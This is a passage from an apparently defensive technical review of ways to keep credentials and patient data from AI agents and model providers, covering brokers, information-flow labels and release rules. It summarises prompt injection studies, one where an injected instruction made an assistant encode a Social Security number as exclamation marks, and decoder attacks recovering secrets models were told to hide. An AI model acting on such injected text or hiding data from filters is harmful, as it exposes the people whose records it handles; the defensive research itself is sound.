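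Maiti's claim that the broker eliminates this whole class of exposure is therefore a prediction about a design. The deployment is better evidence that the problem exists than that the broker solves it. A company that handles hospital data had a dozen keys in one start-up file, and routine cleanup removed them within a day.

The third system, Corvic Security Vault, is a commercial product. Code that an agent runs names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests to that connector's configured address. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report tests of the vault that they ran in their own account on 27 September. All five work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

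The test scripts ran where the agent's code would run. They searched the environment, 12 common locations for credential files and the headers of a prepared request. They also sent requests to three websites that echo what they receive and to an unrelated service, and tried to reach the cloud company's own credential service. They found no secret in any of these places. A sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing, but this one had a connection, because a request to GitHub succeeded even though the script supplied no credential. All 16 checks had the expected security outcome.

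One of the two connectors did not work. The vault put the key for an economic data service in a header, but the service expected it in the web address, so the login failed. Kenney and colleagues scored working connections separately from security, so the total is still 16 out of 16.

The researchers acknowledge several gaps in their testing. They did not check what happens when an approved service redirects a request, which could send the credential to the wrong place. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored credentials, separates customers or keeps its logs. No model tried to get round the vault, and they name a test against prompt injection as the most valuable next step. They rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. By their judgement, the risk from a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15 on a 25-point scale, because a token with permission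 to delete data can still be used to delete it when the token is stored in a vault.

Together, CapSeal and the Corvic vault provide good evidence that a broker can keep a key out of an agent's reach, which is the main requirement here. There is much less evidence that brokers prevent misuse of the access they provide.

### Short-lived credentials and old keys

A credential can still leak despite these precautions, so it helps if it expires quickly. Suppose the secrets manager creates a new staging password for each test run and revokes it after 15 minutes. If the password ends up in a transcript that the provider keeps for 30 days, it is useless for nearly all of that time. Some brokers support this. Infisical's, for example, lets customers use either fixed credentials or ones that the system generates on demand. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse during those 15 minutes or retrieve patient records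 already accessed with the password.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keys that nobody can copy. Each key would stay inside a hardware chip and work for only one service, and a person would approve what the agent may do with it. This is a design for a future standard, so firms can't rely on it yet.

Longer-lived secrets need rotation, which means issuing a new credential and cancelling the old one. A firm should do this on a schedule and after any suspected exposure. If an agent has printed its environment, every secret in it needs replacing, including those the task never used. The clinic's agent read all four secrets in `.env` when it needed one, so the firm has four to rotate. A broker makes rotation easier because the firm updates each credential in one place.

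The deleted key in the clinic's version history needs the same treatment. An agent that searches the history for when the date bug appeared may print the key, which may still work because removing it from the current files did not cancel it. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many secrets in public GitHub repositories still worked long after someone had committed them.

Rewriting the history to remove the key may leave other copies of it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that secrets developers had removed from 107 skill repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies. The clinic's firm should cancel the key with the service that issued it and treat cleaning up the history as optional.

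### The clinic's staging database

If the staging database held only invented patients, starting the test through a secrets manager with a short-lived password would probably be good enough. The worst likely outcome would be that the provider receives a password that has expired. The clinic's staging database is a copy of the live system, so a broker is worth the extra work:

1. Create a database account for the test that can only read, and only from the tables the test uses.
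2. Give that account's password to the broker, and run the broker outside the agent's sandbox under a different user account.
3. Let the sandbox connect to the broker but not to the database.
4. Have the broker refuse any other destination and limit the number of rows per query.
5. Cancel the old staging password, replace the other three secrets and cancel the key in the version history.

The firm can check the result by capturing the traffic, searching the model turns for the new password, and confirming that the test logged in.

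These steps let the test query the staging database without the password entering the context, but they don't hide patient data in the results, which may include names and dates of birth. If the agent queries all bookings with an odd date format, the broker will log in and return them, and the tool will send them to the provider. A read-only account doesn't prevent this, because the query only reads data.

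Maiti lists three controls for this problem: limits on which rows an account can read, limits on which columns it can read, and a record of every query. For the date bug, the firm could create a database view (a stored query that behaves like a table) with only a booking number and the date exactly as someone entered it, so the broker would have no names to return. If another bug depended on a patient's name or address, the firm would need a way to track those values after they leave the database.

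## Labelling data and tracking where it goes

A file allowance limits what an agent can open, and a broker limits what it can log in to, but neither tracks the data afterwards. Once the clinic's failing test has printed a patient's record, the agent can copy it into a new file, a bug report or the next model turn. Information-flow control software tracks data by attaching a label to each piece, passing the label on to anything the agent derives from that piece, and checking the label before the data goes anywhere. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976.

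### How labels combine

An information-flow label is a mark on data that lists who may receive it. Suppose the clinic's software firm labels its source code {clinic, provider} and labels the patient file and `.env` {clinic}. Here "clinic" includes the firm, which works on the clinic's behalf.

Labels have an order, from less to more restrictive. Label A is at or below label B, written A ⊑ B, if A permits every reader that B permits. So {clinic, provider} ⊑ {clinic}. The order is partial because some pairs of labels cannot be ranked. For example, {clinic, provider} and {clinic, auditor} each permit a reader that the other excludes.

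When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that respects both. For sets of readers, it is the intersection:

{clinic, provider} ⊔ {clinic} = {clinic, provider} ∩ {clinic} = {clinic}

If a test reads both the source code and the patient file, only the clinic may receive its output. Adding more data can shorten the list of permitted recipients but never lengthen it.

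A sink is a place that can receive data, such as a website, a file or the model's server. Data may go to a sink only if every recipient there is a permitted reader. For example, an email to the clinic and an outside auditor would fail this check if it contained anything from a patient file that the auditor isn't permitted to read.

Most systems for agents add a second label, for integrity, which marks data as trusted or untrusted. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. This label guards against prompt injection. For example, if an agent has read a stranger's web page, the system can stop it from making a payment based on that page. Data minimisation depends on the first label, but researchers have mostly tested these systems against prompt injection.

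### FIDES

An influential early design came from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES around the ordinary agent loop. It works like this:

1. When a tool returns data, a small program around that tool attaches the labels. For an email, the permitted readers are the sender and the recipients.
2. If the data's label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`.
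3. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also put a question about the contents to a quarantined model, a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into another labelled variable.
4. If the model does need to see the contents, it can open the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the policy for that tool and blocks the call if it fails.

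Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. A basic GPT-4o agent without checks carried out 152 of the prompt injection attacks. No attack succeeded with FIDES's checks on.

The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. Across the four environments, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with checks, because hiding data in variables left more tools available. With OpenAI's o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

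These results provide little evidence about keeping confidential data from the model. In the experiments, FIDES put only untrusted data into variables, so confidential data from a trusted source went straight into the model's context.

FIDES also does not track what an agent's choices reveal. If an agent contacts one website when a patient has diabetes and another when the patient does not, anyone who can see which site it contacted learns the diagnosis, even though the agent sent no medical data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this omission as deliberate. Costa and colleagues accepted it because a stricter rule would block nearly all outside communication once an agent had read anything confidential.

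### Flowsh

FIDES needs to know what a tool will do before the agent calls it. That is feasible for a tool that sends email, but a shell command such as "run the tests" might open any file on the machine. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, a group that includes several of the people behind FIDES, therefore track each command while it runs. Their system, Flowsh, works as follows:

1. It starts the command in a sandbox and gives it the label of the agent's context.
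2. A monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens. Flowsh joins each file's label to the command's.
3. A proxy checks each network request before it leaves. If the command's label does not permit the destination, the proxy does not send the request, and the agent can ask the user to approve a retry.
4. Changes to files stay in a temporary layer until the command ends. Flowsh then applies them if the policy allows it, and otherwise asks the user.
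5. The command's output and every file it changed receive the final label, which Flowsh stores on the disk with the file so that it lasts beyond the session.

The final label is therefore the join of everything that might have influenced the command:

output label = context ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

Labelling data deals with the two commands that bypass a deny rule in Claude Code. A `grep -r` search and a test that opens the patient file both get the label {clinic}, however the command is written.

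Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks they wrote and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of shell work. They also ran 19 attacks on the office tasks. Once the malicious text reached the model, they gave the attacker full control of the model's output, so the security results did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. All tests used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and each ran three times.

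| Setup | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions, perfect approver | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 0% |
| Flowsh, perfect approver | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0% |
| No restrictions, no approver | 94.1% | 0 | 77.9% | 100% |
| Flowsh, no approver | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0% |

The perfect approver rejected every command that an attack had influenced and accepted all others. Real users are less careful, and Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that people approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The cut from 6.7 requests to 1.2 may therefore matter more than the identical attack rates in the first two rows suggest.

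Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of office tasks that did not mix untrusted and confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that did. With the approver, it failed 86 runs on Terminal-Bench, but some of these failures were unrelated to labels: 44 were on tasks that the unrestricted agent never completed either, and another 21 occurred because Flowsh shuts down background programs when a command ends. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

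The tested policy allowed a network request if the destination was a permitted reader or if the command had read only trusted data. The second condition would be a problem at the clinic. The clinic's own patient file would presumably count as trusted, so the agent could send it to any website until it had read something untrusted. Kim and colleagues note that a firm can remove this condition, which would lead to more approval requests, but they did not test Flowsh without it.

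### Whether the provider counts as a recipient

Suppose the clinic's firm installs Flowsh, removes that exception and labels the patient file {clinic}. The agent runs the failing test, and the output, which contains a patient's record, correctly receives the label {clinic}. Flowsh would stop the agent from sending this output to a website. But it doesn't stop the agent tool from sending the output to the provider in the next model turn, because it checks only what shell commands do.

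Kim and colleagues assume that no adversary can observe the agent's requests to the model or the replies. By default, an unlabelled file is readable only by "User", but nothing in their design stops its contents from reaching a hosted model such as GPT-6.2 Sol.

Several related designs make the same choice:

- Costa and colleagues treat requests to the model as "inconsequential" and check labels only before tool calls.
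- Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, improve on FIDES but still assume that the planning model is trusted.
- *SPA* (2026) describes a planner that checks labels before it displays anything to the user, but applies no such check to its quarantined model, on the grounds that this model "has no external side effects".
- *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) defines an external sink as any destination other than the person whose data it is and the agent itself.

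In effect, these designs add the provider to every set of readers. The word "quarantined" can also mislead, because a quarantined model has no access to tools but still receives the data. In the FIDES tests, the quarantined model was GPT-4o, which also did the planning, so data hidden from the planner could still go to the same company.

The assumption makes sense for preventing prompt injection by outsiders, which is the problem these researchers set out to solve. It would also suit a firm whose contracts allow the provider to receive everything in the project. It doesn't suit data minimisation, which concerns what the provider itself receives. Anyone assessing a product that advertises information-flow control should therefore ask first whether it checks labels before sending data to the model.

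Other researchers do treat the provider as a possible privacy risk. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, treat the model's provider as one more external service, which may receive only the data that the user has authorised. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, assume that the provider is curious but not malicious, and that it logs requests, may keep them and may have to hand them over to a court. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the model should be treated as an untrusted component, and that the system should never return secret data to an untrusted component that is not authorised to see it. That paper is concerned with how the model might behave rather than what the provider might keep, but the same authorisation check would address both.

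### Checking labels before each model turn

FIDES would need only a small change to treat the model's server as a sink. At each step, its planner chooses between querying the model, calling a tool and finishing. Costa and colleagues point out that the system could check the policy at that moment, whichever of the three it chose, instead of only before tool calls. If the pieces of text in a request have the reader sets S₁, S₂, … Sₙ, the tool may send the request only if

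provider ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

The intersection has to cover the whole context, because the agent resends all of it each turn. One restricted line would block every later model turn until the tool removed the line. Checking each output before adding it to the context is better. If the provider is not a permitted reader, the tool keeps the output in a variable on the user's machine and gives the model only the variable's name. Any quarantined model must run locally or pass the same check.

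Stanley and colleagues built a system called GAAP along these lines. The model receives the user's request and the names of data items, such as "date of birth", but not their values. It writes a plan, which a program on the user's machine carries out. Before any value goes to an outside party, GAAP checks for a stored permission and prompts the user if there is none. The same check applies before the model can see an intermediate result. Even the error message from a blocked call carries a label, because the fact that a call was blocked can reveal something about the data.

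In tests, GAAP stopped every attempt to disclose data without permission and reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 10%. It does not protect anything the user types into the prompt, so a developer who pasted a patient's record there would still send it to the provider. It is designed for personal assistants that book flights or send email through well-defined tools. Stanley and colleagues explain that coding agents are harder to analyse because they write shell scripts as they go. GAAP cannot track these scripts. Flowsh can, but its design assumes that the provider can be trusted. A coding agent that handles patient records would need to track scripts without relying on that assumption.

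The check also has to cover every route off the machine. A check inside the agent loop would not have stopped Grok Build's uploads, which a separate process sent to a separate address. Flowsh's proxy would not have stopped them either, since it handles traffic from the agent's commands, not from the agent tool itself. The firm would have to block the tool's direct internet access and make it send everything through a gateway the firm controls.

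Agyemang and colleagues put their software in roughly that position. The agent sends its model requests to a local proxy, which removes sensitive text and forwards the rest. But an ordinary model request carries no labels, so the proxy has to infer what is sensitive from the text alone. To enforce labels, a gateway would need the agent tool, or the monitor under it, to supply them.

Some servers have hardware that can run a model in a sealed area of memory and prove to the user which program is running there. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this approach, concludes that it can prevent a server's operator from reading data, but calls it a partial defence and finds much weaker evidence for data that an agent stores in long-term memory. A firm could reasonably treat "provider" and "sealed server at the provider" as different readers and allow the second to read more. It would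 still be sending the data, so it would still need to ask whether the task requires them.

### Label creep

Labels can only become more restrictive as data combine, a build-up called label creep, so an agent that works for long enough tends to end up with a context it can send almost nowhere. Suppose a job takes 20 tool calls and one of them, chosen at random, reads a restricted file. If everything goes into one context, an average of 10.5 of the 20 calls will carry the restricted label. If four calls read restricted files, the average rises to 16.8.

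Creep can also spread to files on the disk. Under Flowsh's rules, if a command opens the patient file and also reformats a source file, the source file takes the label {clinic}. If the firm checks labels before model turns, the model can't read that source file the following week, although it contains no patient data. The version history causes a similar problem because Git packs many old files together and Flowsh gives each file on the disk a single label. If one pack contains an old copy of the patient records, any command that opens the pack will produce restricted output, even when the developer only wants to know who last changed the date code.

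Using several agents with separate contexts can help. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps by running a simulation without a language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among five agents, and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive information kept the sensitive label from then on. They defined the loss as the share of tool calls that introduced or carried that label.

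The loss was smaller when more agents could communicate directly, because information did not pass through other agents and restrict them on the way. The rank correlation between the density of direct links and the loss was very strong (−0.96), but it came from only nine arrangements. It measures how consistently the loss fell as density rose, not how much it fell. With four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central agent increased the loss by only about 5 percentage points over the ideal arrangement.

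Adding agents reduced the loss further, as did giving all the sensitive calls to the same few agents. The clinic could easily do the second by having one agent with a local model handle everything that involves patient records. No arrangement eliminated the loss, though, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels. Their simulation counts labels, not failed tasks, so it does not show how much useful work would be lost in practice.

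Better planning by the model is another remedy. In existing systems, the model receives no information about the rules until the system blocks a call. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues introduced Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the label of its context and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, the model must output a reason for needing the contents and a list of the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data once, instead of requesting approval at every later step. A ten-item to-do list in one email then requires one prompt instead of ten.

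On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals over the benchmark instead of 36.8, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On a second benchmark, WASP, it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, but the tasks were simple, such as upvoting a post.

Prudentia's variables, like those in the FIDES tests, hide only untrusted data. The approach should also work for confidential data, since a model given the rules could avoid opening `.env` or searching the patient folder without good reason. Such planning matters more if the provider counts as a recipient, because a restricted context would then stop the agent from using the model, whereas in FIDES it only blocks some of the agent's tools.

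More precise tracking would reduce label creep at its source. If an agent reads ten files and bases its answer on one, the answer needs only that file's label. But language models mix all their input, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the only safe assumption at present is that every input influenced the output. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method for estimating which inputs mattered. In one test it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That miss rate may be acceptable if the method is one of several defences against prompt injection, but it looks too high for patient records, because a single wrongly dropped label could allow a record to be sent to the provider.

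### Labelling files that nobody has marked

Someone or something has to supply the labels for a local project, and in most of these experiments the researchers did. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues worked them out from the tasks. Kim and colleagues set the file labels for each office task by hand and marked all the task files in Terminal-Bench as trusted and public. The results therefore show how well the systems work when the labels are right.

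The clinic's repository has 2,000 files and no labels. The firm first has to choose a default for unmarked files:

| Default label | If someone forgets to mark a file | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| {clinic, provider} | A new export of patient records can go to the provider | An exposure that nobody can reverse |
| {clinic} | The model cannot read a harmless source file | A delay while someone marks the file |

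The restrictive default is safer, and rules for whole folders make it workable. The firm could label the booking code and its tests {clinic, provider} with a single rule and leave everything else restricted. This resembles a file allowance, except that programs on the machine can still use restricted files. A catalogue of personal data, if the firm has one, could supply many of the labels.

Files can lose their labels when they are copied. A developer might copy three patient records into the tests folder, where the folder rule would label them {clinic, provider}. Flowsh would carry over their original label if the agent made the copy, but not if the developer made it in an ordinary editor, which runs outside Flowsh's sandbox. Flowsh keeps labels in extended attributes, which are extra information that the file system attaches to a file. Git does not store these, so a fresh copy of the repository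 on a colleague's computer would start without the labels.

Automatic detection could catch some of these mistakes. Agyemang and colleagues tested detectors on 1,300 invented prompts that contained 4,014 sensitive items. Fixed patterns caught every email address and Amazon access key, but missed all personal names, postal addresses and passwords. After the researchers added a tool that recognises names, these shares still got through:

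| Type of item | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Postal addresses | 6.0% |
| Personal names | 12.3% |
| Organisation names | 25.9% |
| Employee IDs | 79.8% |

The detectors did worst on descriptions that identify people without naming them, such as "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". At least part of the description survived in 95% of these cases, though the test counted any remaining run of four characters as survival.

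These figures matter less for labelling whole files than for removing individual items. A detector that misses one name in eight will still find plenty in a file of 1,200 patients, and a single match is enough to restrict the file. It is much less reliable for a test file that contains one patient. False alarms would also be a problem, because programmers' names appear in comments throughout the source code, and restricting every file that contains a name could block the model from much of the project. It would be better to set most labels with folder rules and use the detector to alert a person when a file in an open folder looks like patient data.

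### The clinic's next model turn

Suppose the firm has set its labels, tracks shell commands as Flowsh does and checks for the provider before each model turn. The agent now starts on the date bug. Each row shows what would happen to that step's output by itself:

| What the agent does | Files that the command opens | Label of the output | Next model turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the booking code | Source files | {clinic, provider} | Sent |
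| Runs the failing test | Source files and the patient file | {clinic} | Blocked |
| Searches the project for dates | All 2,000 files | {clinic} | Blocked |
| Opens `.env` | `.env` | {clinic} | Blocked |

Without labels, the output of all four steps would have gone to the provider. Unlike a sandbox that blocks the patient file, labels block only the transfer to the provider, so the test can still run and open the file, and the developer can read the result on the screen.

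The job can continue if the tool keeps the output in a variable. The model receives the variable's name, `test_output_1`, and can call a local program to process it. For example, it could write a short script that checks the patient file and prints any date the booking code cannot read. The script would find the malformed date, but its output would also have the label {clinic}, because the script opened the patient file.

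The same is true of everything else that might help. Even if the test prints only "1 failed", that line is still labelled {clinic}. A local model could read the output and send the remote model a question without any patient details, as Jiang and colleagues trained theirs to do with private code. But the question would also be labelled {clinic}, because the local model wrote it after reading restricted data. The labels record where text came from, not what it contains, so a harmless question gets the same label as a copied medical record.

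FIDES can partly address this by limiting its quarantined model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list. The label then records how little the reply can reveal, so a policy could allow a yes or no where it would block free text. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature, and it would not be enough for the clinic, because the model needs to see the date exactly as someone typed it. To send the provider that date, the firm has to lift the label deliberately, which is called declassification, and it needs rules for when an agent or a developer may do so.

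## Deciding what protected data may be released

Useful software has to reveal something about the data it protects. For example, a login page that rejects a password reveals that the password is wrong. The clinic's firm needs a declassification rule that lets one malformed date reach the provider but not the rest of the patient file.

### Four questions about a release

*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts earlier research on rules for releasing protected data by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

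An exact test of what a system reveals compares its outputs for two versions of the secret data that agree on the fact the rule allows it to release. If an outsider sees the same output for both, the system has revealed nothing else. The clinic's firm could run this test with two invented patient files that share one malformed date and differ in every name, address and booking. The provider should receive identical text in both cases. This works for an ordinary script, but a language model's wording varies from run to run, so different outputs would be weak evidence of a leak.

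A rule that limits what data may be released can fail if it doesn't specify who chooses the data. For example, a shop might be allowed to log up to four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits the shop logs can pick different ones each time and collect the whole number.

If a firm limits where releases happen, for example to one script, it has only that script to inspect closely. A rule about when data may be released ties the release to an event. A software company might release a licence key only after payment, and the clinic's firm might release a date only while the bug is open.

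### Releases that an attacker cannot steer

Prompt injection lets outsiders influence an agent, so a release rule also has to work when someone is trying to exploit it. Under robust declassification, an attacker can affect neither whether a system releases information nor which information it releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give an example much like this one, where `z` is secret and `y` is public:

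`if x then y := declassify(z)`

The program passes if the attacker can change neither `x` nor `z`. Someone who tampers with the system then learns no more than someone who only watches it. If the attacker can set `x`, the program fails, because `x` decides whether the release happens. It also fails if the attacker can get a different secret copied into `z`.

At the clinic, a script passes if it always reads the date-of-birth column and only the developer can start it. A script that takes the column name from the bug report fails, because anyone able to file a report could write "diagnosis" there and the script would release diagnoses. A script that the agent writes after reading the report also fails, because hidden instructions in the report could shape the code.

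Even the good script is vulnerable if patients type their own dates of birth into a booking form. Anyone could then trigger a release by typing a bad date, or type instructions for the model instead of a date. Myers and colleagues allow for cases like this with endorsement, an explicit step that treats a piece of untrusted data as trusted and so gives outsiders limited influence. A format check that accepts only digits and separators could serve as that step. A stranger could still trigger a release but couldn't pass written instructions to the model.

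Robustness does not limit how much a system releases. A program that sends the provider all 1,200 records every night is robust if no attacker can alter it. Flowsh makes an exception for commands that have read nothing but trusted data. Kim and colleagues describe this exception as robust declassification, and it does not limit the amount released either.

### Masking, pseudonyms and summaries

To fix some bugs, the model needs more than a date. If a note on a booking crashes the software, for example, the model may have to see the note. The usual way to protect people named in such text is a fixed filter that masks names and other recognisable identifiers. Agyemang and colleagues found that filters miss some names, and even a perfect filter can leave a person identifiable from the other details.

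Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured this with invented interviews based on real people who have public web pages. They removed direct identifiers, then asked 12 configurations of AI models, nearly all with web search, to name the person. These are the average results on 143 interviews:

| Further treatment of the interview | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names, places and similar items masked | 62.0% |
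| The same, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Passages removed by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a job description combined with a project and a time period may contain hardly any names. False details worked better, but several models detected the contradictions and discounted them as transcription errors.

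These percentages do not measure how many patients a provider could identify, because the people had all described themselves publicly on Reddit and the sample included only interviews that at least one configuration had already solved. But attacks on real data have worked too. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI tools to link six of 24 published interviews with scientists to specific research works. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents the sparsest version of a well-known set of film ratings. The agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In another test, agents linked records to people without being asked to.

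A pseudonym replaces a real value with a realistic false one. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial of 100 queries in which a model recovered none of the original values behind pseudonyms and 1.53% of those behind visible placeholders. Both figures are low, and the trial was small. It also measured only whether the model could recover hidden values, whereas the attacks by Wen and Li used the details that had not been hidden.

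A pseudonym must also be impossible to calculate from the original. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that releasing a reversible transformation of a secret amounts to releasing the secret. Hashing dates of birth would therefore be a mistake, because 110 years contain only about 40,000 dates and anyone who knows the hash function can try them all almost instantly.

Summaries can also reveal protected data. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe an agent that knows why someone is unavailable and has to help arrange a meeting. The agent could remove words such as "medical" from its summary, but the pattern of free times might still suggest regular treatment. The coordinator needs only one suitable time, so the agent should send that instead of a summary.

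### Outputs with a fixed form

A meeting time is an example of a typed output, a value that has to fit a fixed form such as a date, a number or a choice from a list. Xu and colleagues built a system called MNC around such outputs:

1. The application lists possible disclosures, from a full explanation to a bare confirmation.
2. The system removes those that would not let the recipient do its job.
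3. It sends the least risky one that remains, with a machine-readable contract that states the purpose, recipient and expiry time, and whether the recipient may forward or store it.

In 600 runs of group tasks with three small open models, reading the agents' internal messages improved an attacker's guesses about private facts by up to 32.6 percentage points when the agents shared everything, but by only 3.5 points with MNC. The agents also completed more tasks with MNC, 56.7% instead of 37.3%. A simpler version that always sent a short confirmation reduced the attacker's gain just as much and completed 52.8% of tasks, so most of the privacy benefit came from the fixed form.

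The contract matters after the first recipient has the data. When Xu and colleagues rewrote messages without enforcing a contract, 99.9% of forbidden attempts to forward, log, store or later retrieve them succeeded, compared with 0.4% when the contract was enforced. But MNC can enforce a contract only inside the system it controls, which would not include a provider's servers.

Some tasks need evidence that a short confirmation can't supply. On 400 cases chosen to include such tasks, MNC completed fewer than agents that shared everything (68.4% versus 86.5%), but it also exposed forbidden information in far fewer (4.2% versus 58.4%). For patient records, the lower completion rate seems worth accepting, since a developer can take over the failed jobs.

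### Why the model should not judge its own output

Having a local model read the patient file and decide what to tell the remote one would be convenient, but it could release more protected data than necessary. Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to reveal more than they need to. A model can also reveal a secret in text that looks harmless to anyone who reads it.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, demonstrated this with eight commercial models:

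1. They put a random number in the model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it.
2. They gave the model harmless tasks, such as listing other numbers of the same length.
3. They trained a decoder, usually a small language model, on answers for which they knew the secret.
4. They used the decoder to guess new secrets from the answers alone.

All eight models refused every direct request for the secret number, but in the best configurations the decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% of Opus's secrets and 44% of Gemini's. With eight digits, it got at most 41% of individual digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

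The leak probably occurs because models avoid the protected value. If a model lists hundreds of two-digit numbers and never writes 47, the omission reveals that 47 is the secret. Stronger instructions can make the leak worse. With Opus, the decoder got 5.4% of digits right after a terse instruction to keep the number private and 64.3% after a long, emphatic one.

A second experiment used facts about one user, such as health conditions, instead of numbers. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder to infer from Opus's routine writing whether a given fact had been in its context. The decoder's rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 31.9 percentage points. For a model that looked for the fact in the text, the difference was 5.8 points. A reviewer who reads the output for leaks would likewise miss much of what the decoder can detect.

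To carry out this attack, the attacker needs many answers from the same model and must know how long the secret is. Open-ended prompts leaked almost nothing about the numbers. A provider is unlikely to build a decoder for the clinic's local model just to learn a date of birth.

Prompt injection is a more practical danger. In a third experiment, an injected instruction made a personal assistant encode each digit of a US Social Security number as a count of exclamation marks. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus nearly always wrote out the number in its reasoning, where a filter could have caught it, but Gemini never did.

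Telling a model to protect privacy also has mixed results. When Wen and Li instructed their models not to identify anyone, the average success rate fell to 21.6%. But 58% of the answers that withheld the name still described the person in detail.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* does better with a separate judge, a second model call that receives only the protected records and the proposed output and returns "safe" or "blocked". The paper reports very low leakage, partly because such a narrow question is hard to manipulate. But this judge also checks for related meaning, so it could miss data encoded as a count of exclamation marks. At the clinic it would have to run locally, because it reads the patient records. A fixed script that can output only a date avoids both problems.

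### Approval by a person

A person can recognise a bad release that no rule covers, but only if they read the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Because the paper examined only reports of incidents, it cannot show how often approval prevented one.

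According to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), people pay less attention to warnings the more often they see them. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the work in another way, which could catch a bad edit in time but could not take back a file the tool has already sent.

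Better approval prompts would help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show only a one-line command, which gives the user little basis for a decision. Of the designs it compares, prompting only for risky actions was the only one that promised both security and less fatigue, but no product had adopted it.

The prompt for approving a release should show the exact text and the recipient. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) also ties the approval to both. Each one-time release covers one operation by one agent process, one recipient, a fingerprint of the exact content and particular versions of the source files, and it has a deadline. If any of these changes, the approval is no longer valid. A successful send uses up the approval, and if the system cannot tell whether a send succeeded, it does not retry automatically. A person cannot approve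 sending data that exceeds the recipient's sensitivity limit. Unlike FIDES and Flowsh, Agent libOS also checks requests to the model.

One-time approval suits an email better than a model turn, because the context changes with every turn and each turn would need a new approval. When only a single date needs to be released, it makes more sense to create a copy of it with a less restrictive label. Agent libOS requires a special permission for such relabelling, which the agent's built-in memory tools cannot request.

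Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks. All 119 actions it carried out were authorised, and it refused none that the rules permitted. A simpler design that only asked for confirmation let through 20 unauthorised actions out of 64. In 12 further runs with a real model, the agent safely completed every task, including jobs such as repairing code and refunding a customer. These tests covered far more than the release mechanism, and none measured whether a person reading a release request would make the right decision.

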